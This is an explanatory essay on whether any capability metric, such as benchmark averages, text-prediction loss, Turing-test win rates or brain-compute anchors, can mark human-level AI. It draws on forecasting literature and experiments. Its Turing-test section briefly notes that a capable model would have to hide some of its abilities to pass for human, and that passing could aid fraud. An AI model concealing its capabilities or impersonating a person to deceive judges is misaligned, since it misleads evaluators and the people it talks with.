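# Whether any capability metric can mark human-level AI

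## What a metric would have to do to mark human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across cognitive tasks. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they do not agree on what AGI means. Forecasters have argued for decades about when human-level AI will arrive. One of their standard methods starts with a *capability metric*, a number that expresses how much an AI system can do. They plot the best value for each past year and extend the trend (*extrapolation*) to find the date when it reaches the *threshold*, the value at which a system counts as human-level.

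Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) describe a current example of the method. Its metric is the difficulty of the tasks that a model completes half the time, which by the original estimate doubles every seven months. A steady doubling is easy to extrapolate, but the trend doesn't establish which level of difficulty counts as human-level. Forecasters have to get that threshold from somewhere else, and critics of the method hold that nobody knows where.

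### What "human-level" leaves open

One problem is that "human-level AI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans the AI must match, on which tasks, and at what cost and speed.

People differ enormously at any given task, which the essay *Keep the Future Human* raises as a problem for the whole idea of human-level intelligence. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on AI forecasting questions, reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to a level above every human. The date when chess programs reached human level can therefore shift by decades depending on which humans are the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds differences in culture, schooling and access to tools, and concludes that the statement "this system performs at the level of a human"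 has no well-defined reference point.

One possible reference point comes from *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which puts AGI at roughly the median individual performance of today's humans. It specifies today's humans because people become more capable with better tools and textbooks, which raises the threshold. In chess, for example, the highest human rating on record is 2882, and AI Impacts thinks it would probably be lower if top players had no chess programs to learn from. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework avoids a single reference point by using several levels, each tied to a percentile of human performance, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels still needs further specification.

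Experimenters collect a *human baseline*, the measured score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Even a careful baseline can mislead. Suppose three people take three tests, and each scores 80 on one test (a different one for each person) and 35 on the other two. The mean score on every test is 50, but nobody reaches 50 on all three, so a threshold of "the human mean on all tests" would exclude everyone in the sample. The median on each test is 35, and all three people would meet a threshold set there.

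Definitions of AGI also disagree about which tasks count. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman describes AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance "at all tasks", while OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares the two and asks which tasks should count if not all of them do, and what standard to use for measuring human capability at each.

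Requiring AI to match humans at all work is a strict condition. AI Impacts (2014) gives the example of an AI that cannot fully replace waiters because a few diners prefer a human one. Denying that this AI is human-level sets the bar too high for most purposes, but a lower bar creates other problems. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser and gives slightly worse haircuts at a tiny fraction of the price. If those haircuts don't count as matching human work, AI could replace everybody without ever becoming human-level. If they do count, the criterion is whether buyers prefer the machine given its price, and many ordinary machines already meet it.

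A metric for human-level AI would also have to account for cost. AI Impacts distinguishes human level *at any cost* from human level *at human cost*. A system that reproduces one person's work for ten billion dollars a year meets only the first standard. That standard matters for how people will react to human-level AI and whether such a system might acquire resources illicitly, while the second matters for jobs and economic growth. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts warned that the expensive version could plausibly arrive years before the affordable one, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they have never distinguished them. Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 included cost in their definition of "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply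 than human workers".

The specification needs to state speed separately, since an early system might be more expensive than a person and also far slower. It also needs to state the working conditions, because they affect the scores of both models and people. A test score measures a model together with its *harness*, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test. People's scores likewise depend on their tools and time limits.

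Filling in all these blanks still would not produce a machine that resembles a person. Grace observed that skills develop at different rates, so a system that finally has every human skill will be far beyond human level in many of them; a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been vastly better than people at arithmetic. The reference entry *Relative ability*, on the forum LessWrong, advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it suggests a human-style balance of abilities. The list of a system's scores on separate tasks is its *capability profile*. A profile far above human scores on some tasks and far below them on others is *jagged*, which makes it awkward to summarize in a single number.

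### The missing height on the graph

In a 2013 article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser described what the graph method requires. Some forecasters had extended hardware trends, which give no information about when anyone will write the software. Others had estimated what share of human abilities programs could already match and how fast that share was growing. Muehlhauser objected that it is unclear how to divide up human abilities or how much each one matters.

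Muehlhauser did not dismiss extrapolation. Philip Tetlock's long study of political predictions had found simple trend extrapolation hard to beat, and the method had also worked in AI, for computer chess. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would defeat the human world champion. Of the 43 answers Muehlhauser reports, one named the correct year, 1997. Thirteen fell between 1992 and 1995, twenty-eight fell in 1998 or later (eleven of those in 2010 or later), and one was "never". Forecasters who just extended the existing trend, including Ray Kurzweil, were almost exactly right.

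The Elo rating system scores both people and chess programs by their wins and losses, so the human champion's rating marked the level programs had to reach years before any of them reached it. Muehlhauser wanted a similar measure for AI as a whole but knew of none. Progress on it would have to be predictable enough to extrapolate, and it would need a level that "robustly implies the arrival of Strong AI", his term for human-level AI.

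Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy ran into the same gap eight years later. He was interested in transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and in particular AI that could automate scientific and technological advance. This differs from human parity but poses the same forecasting problem. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) he reproduced a hypothetical chart on which "AI impressiveness" climbs until it crosses a line, and he judged that experts would fiercely dispute any definition of the vertical axis. Programs beat every human at chess long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, so AI has not followed a convenient scale that rises at regular intervals from a fourth-grade science exam to a fifth-grade one and on up to a PhD and Nobel-worthy research.

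Karnofsky could also imagine AI progressing in other orders. It might match insects, then mice, then monkeys, and match a fourth-grader only at the very end, with almost no warning. The researchers he knew couldn't settle the question, because one would call a result huge and another would call the same result minor. Even with humans, an observer who had never seen a child grow up couldn't tell that an eight-year-old was a third of the way to making an important scientific discovery.

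He hoped instead to forecast from underlying quantities, and compared this to watching water heat up. Water at 150° Fahrenheit shows no sign of bubbling, but someone who has watched it warm from 70° can predict that it will bubble at 212°. The analogy is good, but people know the boiling point because they have boiled water before, and someone forecasting human-level AI has no earlier case from which to learn the threshold.

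In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that projecting a metric doesn't tell us what AI will be able to do when it reaches a given value. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. Anyone can project perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, but nobody can say in advance which perplexity corresponds to which standard of chess; researchers have to run the model and find out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows where on the graph AI could kill everyone, either. They add that new algorithms may make the graph irrelevant before the line reaches that point.

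The perplexity example is strong evidence against perplexity as a marker, but weaker evidence against metrics in general, because chess skill had a better metric, the Elo rating, and the champion's rating was known in advance. Whether human-level AI has a comparable metric is an open question.

### What the spacing of a scale can spoil

Two essays from 2026 use measurement theory to criticize the vertical axis of capability graphs. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score is decent evidence that one system is better than another, but not of how much better. The relationship between score and ability could be almost any rising curve, so a small gain in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* considers the practical consequences for typical benchmarks,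 which score a mix of tasks by the fraction completed. She rules out using them to say that a system is some "fraction of the way to AGI" or to extend trendlines. She has fewer objections to measures with natural units, such as Elo ratings or the length of task a system can finish.

A distortion that preserves order does not change whether a system has passed the human baseline, because it moves the human mark and the system scores together. It can, however, change the forecast of when a system will pass. Suppose a metric reads 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years and the threshold is 320. A forecaster who expects the score to keep doubling predicts the crossing in three more years, while one who expects last year's gain of 20 to repeat predicts it in fourteen. A long and regular record can favour one of those curves, but three points cannot, so a forecaster who extends a straight line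 gets a date that depends on the choice of scale.

Lewis compares the situation to early thermometry. Mercury and alcohol expand somewhat differently, so thermometers based on them disagreed, but their makers could calibrate them against freezing and boiling points. AI has very few such external reference points. A human baseline is an obvious candidate.

### Three tasks and an average

An invented example uses a combined score to mark human-level AI. The score combines three tasks worth 100 points each, and humans score 50 on each. A system counts as human-level here if it scores at least 50 on all three.

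| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Lowest ratio to the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| System A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 0.2 |
| System B | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 1.1 |

The natural threshold for the average is 50, because that is the human average. Both systems meet it, and A has a higher average than B even though A does very badly on the third task.

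Raising the threshold enough to exclude every system like A would also exclude B, which beats humans on every task. A system could score 100 on two tasks and just under 50 on the third, for an average just under 250/3, or about 83.3. The threshold would therefore have to be about 83.3 to guarantee at least 50 on every task, and B averages only 55.

Adding tasks makes this worse, because with *n* tasks the guarantee requires an average of 100 − 50/*n*, which is 95 for ten tasks and 99.5 for a hundred. A wider battery of tests may measure generality better, but it also pushes the safe mark towards the maximum, where tests suffer from *saturation*, meaning the best systems score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. On scales without a maximum, no average is high enough, since a sufficiently large lead on one task can offset any failure on another.

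An average below 50 still shows that a system falls short of humans somewhere, and one above 83.3 shows that it does not. Between those scores the average is inconclusive, since A fails with an average of 70 and B succeeds with 55.

Real systems might not be spread across that band the way A and B are. Lewis notes that models that score higher on one AI benchmark tend to score higher on others. If that correlation were strong enough, a cutoff at some middling average score could separate human-level systems from the rest fairly well in practice. But the correlation would have been observed only in the kinds of systems people have built so far, and a new training method could break it.

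### A threshold is always available by definition

The last column of the table shows a simple metric that has a human level. It is the lowest ratio of a system's score to the human score on the same task, with the threshold set at 1. System A fails with 0.2, and System B passes with 1.1. A system reaches 1 if and only if it at least matches humans on every listed task, so the claim that no capability metric has a human level is false if taken literally.

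The lowest ratio is a poor forecasting tool. Computing it requires the complete list of tasks and a human baseline for each. If we add a fourth task on which humans score 50 and B scores 20, B's lowest ratio drops from 1.1 to 0.4, even though B hasn't changed. The trend can also mislead. A's predecessors might have spent ten years climbing from 20 to 100 on the first two tasks while the lowest ratio stayed at 0.2, and a forecaster extending that flat line would conclude that AI would never reach human level.

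The lowest ratio also depends entirely on whatever AI does worst, where extrapolation is least trustworthy. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolating from past performance is often the more reliable method for tasks AI already does with some minimal competence, but is much weaker for tasks it can do only very poorly or not at all.

Other definitions are easier to check. The LessWrong post *Taboo human-level intelligence* quotes a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a machine will outscore at least two of three humans on a two-hour exam before 2040. The interviewers choose questions to favour the humans, everyone has internet access, and a disinterested third party marks the answers blind. The post's author, a physics graduate from a leading research university, was not at all confident of passing. Leaked documents reportedly tied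 AGI, for the purposes of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, to $100 billion in profits, which *Pathways to AGI* treats as a reminder that AGI can be a legal and contractual device. An accountant could verify that threshold, but nothing about human abilities justifies choosing $100 billion over $50 billion.

The interesting question is therefore whether there is a metric that people can measure in advance, that changes predictably, and whose human level people discover rather than declare. This is narrower than asking whether a threshold exists.

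### An unknown level and a missing one

Critics of the graph method often conflate the claim that nobody knows the level of the metric at which AI becomes human-level with the claim that no such level exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares say we don't know how capability metrics correspond to human-level AI. But they propose running the AI to find out, which makes sense only if there is a correspondence to find, at least for a given way of building systems. Muehlhauser likewise thought it might be worth searching for a suitable measure. Karnofsky objects that experts would disagree about any axis, but one of them could still be right.

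The average in the three-task example has the other defect. No value between 50 and 83.3 separates the systems that match humans on every task from those that don't, so further testing can't find one. If the level were merely unknown, someone could propose one, and later systems could provide evidence for it by becoming human-level when they reached it. A pair of systems like A and B supports the claim that no level exists, because the one with the lower value is human-level and the one with the higher value is not. Some authors go further and deny that machine-learning systems have a human level on any genuine metric, but judging that argument requires examining the particular metrics.

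### Four tests for a proposed metric

These distinctions suggest four things to ask of any candidate.

1. Has anyone measured the human mark, with a stated group of people on the same scale as the machines?
2. Is reaching the mark *sufficient*? If a system gets there, does it follow that the system is human-level in the sense its proponents intend?
3. Is reaching it *necessary*? Could a system be human-level and still score below the mark?
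4. Could anyone have known the mark beforehand, or does it become visible only after such a system exists?

Elo meets all four requirements as a measure of chess. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, and a program that plays at the champion's rating is as good as the champion at winning games. The champion's rating was also public long before a machine beat him in 1997. As a measure of human-level AI, Elo fails on sufficiency, because that machine could only play chess. A champion's rating would be necessary if the AI had to match the best person at every task, but matching the median adult would require only weak chess.

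A metric that fails one of these tests can still constrain a forecast. The date it reaches a necessary mark is the earliest possible date for human-level AI, and the date it reaches a sufficient mark is the latest. Suppose the best average on the three tasks is on course to reach 50 in 2030 and 83.3 in 2040. If the trend holds, no system can match humans on all three tasks before 2030, and at least one must do so by 2040. A more precise date requires the separate task scores.

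## Text-prediction loss and passing for a human writer

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its developers train it to give more probability to the token that actually follows. Its *cross-entropy loss* is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in *nats*. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, for an average of 2 bits per token. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, which is 4 here. A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity.

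Forecasters like loss because it falls so regularly as developers build bigger models and train them on more text. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explainer from 2024, describes how a DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted a *scaling law* to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants. More parameters and more data shrink the two fractions towards zero but leave *E* unchanged. The team's fit put *E* at 1.69 nats per token. People often call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test it.

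*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) expresses the law in terms of training computation alone. If developers split their budget sensibly between model size and data, the part of the loss above *E* is 1070/C^0.154 nats per token, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Using a hundred times as much computation halves that part.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its training compute, but it doesn't show which loss counts as human-level. Yudkowsky and Soares complained that nobody can say in advance which perplexity goes with which ability. An obvious remedy is to measure people's loss on the same prediction task.

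### People at the model's task

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tested how well people predict text. He showed subjects the beginning of a passage and had them guess the next character, one of 26 letters or a space, until they got it right. He wanted to know the entropy of English, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have, and he used people as stand-ins for that predictor.

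The number of guesses at each character gives an upper bound on the entropy. An exact copy of the subject would make the same guesses in the same order, so the copy could rebuild the passage from a list of guess counts. The passage therefore can't contain more information than the list. Shannon also derived a lower bound, but as Liu points out, it can fail when the subject doesn't guess optimally.

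Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* converts them to a perplexity between 7 and 60 per token, using an average of 4.5 characters per token. This wide range comes from two people, Shannon's wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, reading one book about Thomas Jefferson. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character instead. Each player divided a bankroll among the 27 characters, and the stake on the correct one came back 27-fold. How fast the money grew showed how much probability the player had placed on the right answers. This gave the same upper bound as Shannon's, 1.3 bits per character.

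A widely repeated estimate of human perplexity, about 12 per word, comes from an unusual extrapolation. Shen and colleagues (2017) had people rate sentences from 0, "clearly inhuman", to 3, "clearly human", and computed a score from the ratio of 3s to 0s. They fitted a cubic curve to the scores and perplexities of their language models, then extended it to the score for human text. The best of those models was a small network of an older design. A 2020 presentation compared the estimate with a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, which made GPT-3 look well short of human level.

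Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) reject the 2017 study's figure of 12 in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, mainly because the human score lay so far beyond any of the models' scores, and a cubic curve can take almost any value outside the data it was fitted to. The 2017 study also didn't test people on predicting words. The 12 is an estimate of how well a model would have to predict before its sentences passed for human ones, which is a different quantity from how well people predict.

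Shlegeris and colleagues directly compared people with language models at next-token prediction. They paid sixty people $30 an hour to guess tokens on a website. Some were staff or advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, and the rest came from a Facebook group. Each player worked through a passage of web text, naming the likeliest next token and then seeing the right answer. The players got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player.

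Some of that gap arises because the players had never studied how the models' vocabulary splits words into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the experimenters counted only tokens that were whole words. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. But five hours is very little compared with the years a professional Go player trains, and nobody knows how good a person could get at this.

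Loss depends on the probability given to the correct token, so the percentage of correct guesses doesn't measure it. People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens at every step, so a second experiment inferred them from comparisons. Fifty-four people saw a passage and two tokens, one from the original text and one that GPT-2 had generated, and chose one of eleven percentages for how likely each was to be the original. If a participant's answers imply that all the other tokens together are nine times as likely as the true one, the participant gave the true one a probability of 1/10. A sample of the other tokens is enough to estimate their combined likelihood, so participants didn't have to compare all 50,000.

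After 1,640 comparisons, the players did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This result is rougher than the first because the method penalizes people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage, some players found the scoring rule hard to understand, and the calculation treats all the players as sharing one set of probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues say they have no good way to measure human perplexity precisely. They say some people could beat the smaller models with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger ones.

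### Why models passed this mark so early

GPT-2 wrote less coherent text than people do and was not generally considered human-level AI. If it could still match or beat people at predicting text, the human score on that task is the wrong threshold for human-level AI.

Predicting text is a different task from writing it. A writer continuing the sentence "The committee met on" needs only one sensible day, while a predictor has to assign the right probabilities to the days of the week, the months and everything else that could follow. Much of a model's training goes into learning details of phrasing that don't affect whether a text makes sense.

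Models also know and remember far more than readers do. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example of a sentence beginning "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has stored the fact will expect "Tupelo", but many readers won't. An English-speaking child meets at most 100 million words by age 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion. Models can also retrieve a name from thousands of words earlier in the text, long after a reader would have forgotten it. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that stored knowledge may account for part of the models' advantage, and warns that a model that predicts text well may still plan poorly.

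Oh and Linzen describe evidence that doesn't require people to state probabilities. Readers slow down at words they didn't expect, so researchers can compare reading times with a model's predictions. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From around 2022, further improvements in prediction made the match worse. The loss at which the match starts to worsen is arguably the best human benchmark anyone has found for loss, because it comes from ordinary reading instead of an unfamiliar guessing game. Mainstream models' losses are now well below that level.

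### Text that a judge can't tell from a human's

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) also used loss as the metric but looked for a different human-level threshold. Their method, which the research institute Epoch calls the Direct Approach, estimates how low a model's loss must go before a judge can no longer tell its output from human writing.

This test relies on the assumption that a model is about as competent as people if judges can't tell its work from theirs. If a model wrote software that didn't work, a judge could use the faults to identify it, so a model that no judge can identify must write software about as well as the people it imitates. But a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from people, since a program can be superb at Go and play nothing like a human.

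The link to loss comes from a standard identity in information theory, which splits cross-entropy into two parts:

loss = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from human text

The entropy arises because people could have continued a text in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss caused by the model's errors. Barnett and Besiroglu identify the entropy with the scaling law's *E*, the irreducible loss. They take the *reducible loss*, which is everything above *E*, to be the divergence per token.

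That divergence also measures how fast a judge can learn. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable each token would be from a human and from the model. The judge starts with even odds and reads a text one token at a time. If the next token is twice as probable from a human, the odds in favour of a human double. In logarithms, each doubling or halving becomes an addition or subtraction, and for a human text the average amount added per token is the divergence. The total moves up and down, but it drifts towards the right answer at that rate. This gives a simple approximation, in the form Liu uses:

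tokens needed ≈ ln(odds the judge requires) / reducible loss

If a model has a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token, a judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs about 230 tokens, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula, which allows for cases in which the evidence misleads the judge, gives about 190. Halving the reducible loss would double the amount of text needed.

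No real judge knows these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people update in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant *slowdown factor*. A judge 50 times slower would need about 11,500 tokens, or nearly 10,000 words at Liu's estimate of 0.85 words per token. Liu puts a typical scientific paper at about 4,000 words. On this reasoning, a model within 0.01 nats of human scientific writing could produce whole papers that an expert couldn't reliably tell from real ones.

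Under Liu's version of the scaling law, reaching a reducible loss of 0.01 would take about 5 × 10³² operations, more than twenty million times the 2 × 10²⁵ that Liu attributes to GPT-4.

### Guesses inside the estimate

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote, so they asked members of the Epoch team for estimates and fitted a distribution with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of about 289. They also had to guess how long a text must stay convincing before the model that produced it could transform the economy. They put the 15th percentile at 3,129 tokens and the 85th at 141,714.

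The answer is extremely sensitive to these guesses because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If judges are 10 times slower than the ideal judge instead of 50, a model must have a fifth of the reducible loss to pass as human for the same length of text, which takes roughly 35,000 times as much computation.

Epoch combined the distributions with projections of spending, hardware prices and improvements in algorithms. Convergence Analysis reports that Epoch's interactive version gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. Liu used the same reasoning but concluded that the first AGI will not be just a scaled-up GPT. He assumed a slowdown of 10 and no improvement in algorithms, and found that GPT-4 should pass for a human writer for about 150 words. To pass for a whole scientific paper, a model would need about two billion times GPT-4's computation, which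 he estimated would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that could narrow some of this uncertainty. Volunteers would see a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The experimenters would then compare the stopping points with those of an ideal judge. Liu made a quick estimate from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game whose players chatted for two minutes and then judged whether they had talked to a person or a bot. They were right in roughly 60% to 70% of games, after reading, by Liu's estimate, 30 to 50 tokens. He compared this with the rate at which an ideal judge would have learned and got a slowdown factor between 5 and 14. This is very rough, because the game used several bots and Liu had a computation estimate only for GPT-4, but it is well below the Epoch team's median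 of 53.

Nuño Sempere's *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* calls the approach elegant and most of its simplifications reasonable. He doubts that human judges are merely slow. A judge who knew about a constant slowdown could correct for it, and he expects that people also misread some evidence for a machine as evidence for a human. He also mentions models whose output is nearly perfect but occasionally has an obvious flaw, such as a badly drawn hand in a picture. The formula uses the average evidence per token, so it doesn't handle a rare but decisive clue well.

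Sempere describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the computation needed for transformative AI. The main condition is that the scaling law continues to hold, which he expects to be the source of most of the uncertainty. The existing fit is also in some doubt, because Epoch later tried to replicate it and found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data.

### Whether the irreducible loss is the entropy of text

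Sempere calls *E* a "dangling parameter" because researchers can estimate it only by fitting it together with the law's other constants. A more serious objection is that *E* might not be the entropy of human text. It is the loss that one family of models, trained on one dataset, would approach with unlimited parameters and data. If the models can use only a limited stretch of preceding text, for example, their loss could level off above the entropy.

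Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the law applies only to the models and data it was fitted to. They also stress that they are looking for an upper bound, because an AI could do useful research long before it could impersonate a researcher.

That answers the objection that competent machines don't need to be humanlike well, but it doesn't correct for a wrong value of *E*. Suppose the true entropy is 0.1 nats per token lower than *E*. A model with an apparent reducible loss of 0.01 would then have a real divergence of 0.11, and the ideal judge would identify the model after 21 tokens instead of 230. Developers would need more computation than the formula predicts, so the formula would no longer give an upper bound.

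An error of 0.1 nats per token is about 0.03 bits per character, and no one knows the entropy of English that precisely. Liu converts the Chinchilla value of *E* to about 0.54 bits per character, while most of the other estimates he collects are around 0.8. Many of those are upper bounds, which are consistent with the Chinchilla figure but can't confirm it to the second decimal place.

The training text also determines which humans the mark refers to. A model that perfectly imitated a random sample of the internet would match the people who write on the internet, including careless writers. To apply the method to scientific research, a forecaster needs to know how loss on scientific papers falls with scale, which the Chinchilla law doesn't provide. Papers also report experimental results. A model could learn to write convincing results without being able to find out which are true, and a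 judge who only reads the text might never notice.

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) translates loss into ability differently, by relating the benchmark scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes to their loss and extending the curves to larger models. If people score 90% on a test, the human-level threshold for that test is the loss at which the curve reaches 90%. The threshold usually differs between tests, so a forecaster still has to decide which tests matter.

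### The Turing test

The Direct Approach resembles a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, except that Turing's judge asks questions. In the usual version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell. The mark for human level is a win rate of 50%, which a machine would get if judges were guessing.

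In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. They analyzed 1,023 games, with conversations of up to five minutes. Some models got brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also got a *persona*, which told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check whether the judges were paying attention.

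| System | Win rate overall | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that both models passed when they had the persona. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual human. In earlier three-player tests with older models, judges detected the machine more than 90% of the time.

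GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is evidence against the slowdown factor. If judges only learned more slowly than an ideal judge, they would still lean towards the truth, and a machine's win rate could approach 50% but not exceed it. These judges leaned towards the wrong answer, which could happen under Sempere's alternative, in which people misread some of the evidence.

The result fits better with the Direct Approach's general claim that a model can pass for human in a short text well before it can in a long one. The median game had only eight messages, and most of the machine's replies were only a few words long because of its persona. A year earlier, Liu had estimated that GPT-4 had a good chance of passing if the test stopped at 150 words.

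Passing for human showed that a machine can take a person's place in a short text conversation with a stranger who is trying to detect it. Jones and Bergen point out that this matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of brief exchanges, whatever it implies about intelligence.

Jones and Bergen describe their Turing test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. GPT-4.5's success in it didn't show that the model was human-level in any broad sense. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly explained their verdicts by a player's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Still, Jones and Bergen doubt that the models won by simple tricks alone, since a machine has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the judge.

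The comparison between prompts shows that passing isn't necessary for human-level ability either. Longer instructions that gave GPT-4.5 a persona raised its win rate from 36% to 73%, but the model had the same underlying abilities when it failed without them. A win rate above 50% is also hard to interpret as a capability score, because it means that people picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the real person, which isn't a sign of superhuman intelligence.

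Jones and Bergen suggest longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts. These changes would make the test harder to pass and bring it closer to the thousands of words used in the Direct Approach. But a very capable machine would still have to hide some of its abilities to pass. One of the judges' more reliable reasons for deciding that a player was human was that the player didn't know something an AI should have known.

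## Training compute compared with the human brain

A forecaster who can't find a capability metric with a human level can instead measure an input to AI systems, such as training compute, which has grown steadily for years. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The Direct Approach also ends with a figure for training compute, but only after an estimate of how well a model must write. Biological forecasts are based on an estimate of how much computation went into a human brain and the assumption that a machine will need a comparable amount. They don't take the model's output into account.

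The best-known of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as the standard for such a model.

### From a brain to a training run

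Cotra started with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report, Scott Alexander gives the simplest version of the calculation. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each carries a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as roughly one FLOP, for a total of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

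An artificial network might need more or fewer operations than a brain to do the same work. To estimate the difference, Cotra compared the performance of human designs with that of their natural counterparts, and AI systems with animals of similar computing capacity. For example, DeepMind's StarCraft player has about as much computing capacity as a honeybee, and she found the two about equally impressive. Alexander had no idea what "impressive" meant here, since the bee and the program do such different things. His objection is fair, and it matters because measuring compute was meant to avoid ranking such different abilities on one scale. Cotra settled on a tenfold penalty for artificial systems, so her human-level model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

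A Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times that, but training a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra assumed that her model would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3, and used scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. By her estimate, training would take roughly *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP, where *H* is the *effective horizon length*, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measured *H* in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second.

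Feedback from a slot machine is immediate, but feedback on starting a company might take ten years. *H* is a few seconds if a model can learn to write books by practising sentences, but far longer if it has to finish whole books before anyone can judge them. Cotra considered *H* the largest uncertainty in her report and used three ranges that together run from one second to 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

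She also made three estimates in other ways:

- The *lifetime anchor* counts the computation in one brain from birth to age 32. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds gives 10²⁴, only about ten times what GPT-3 took. Cotra thought this was far too low, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and raised it by several orders of magnitude.
- The *evolution anchor* counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. That is about 10¹⁶ seconds, times 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment, times 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. The last figure treats every animal as a nematode worm, because all the others are a rounding error.
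- The *genome anchor* keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸, and assumes a long horizon.

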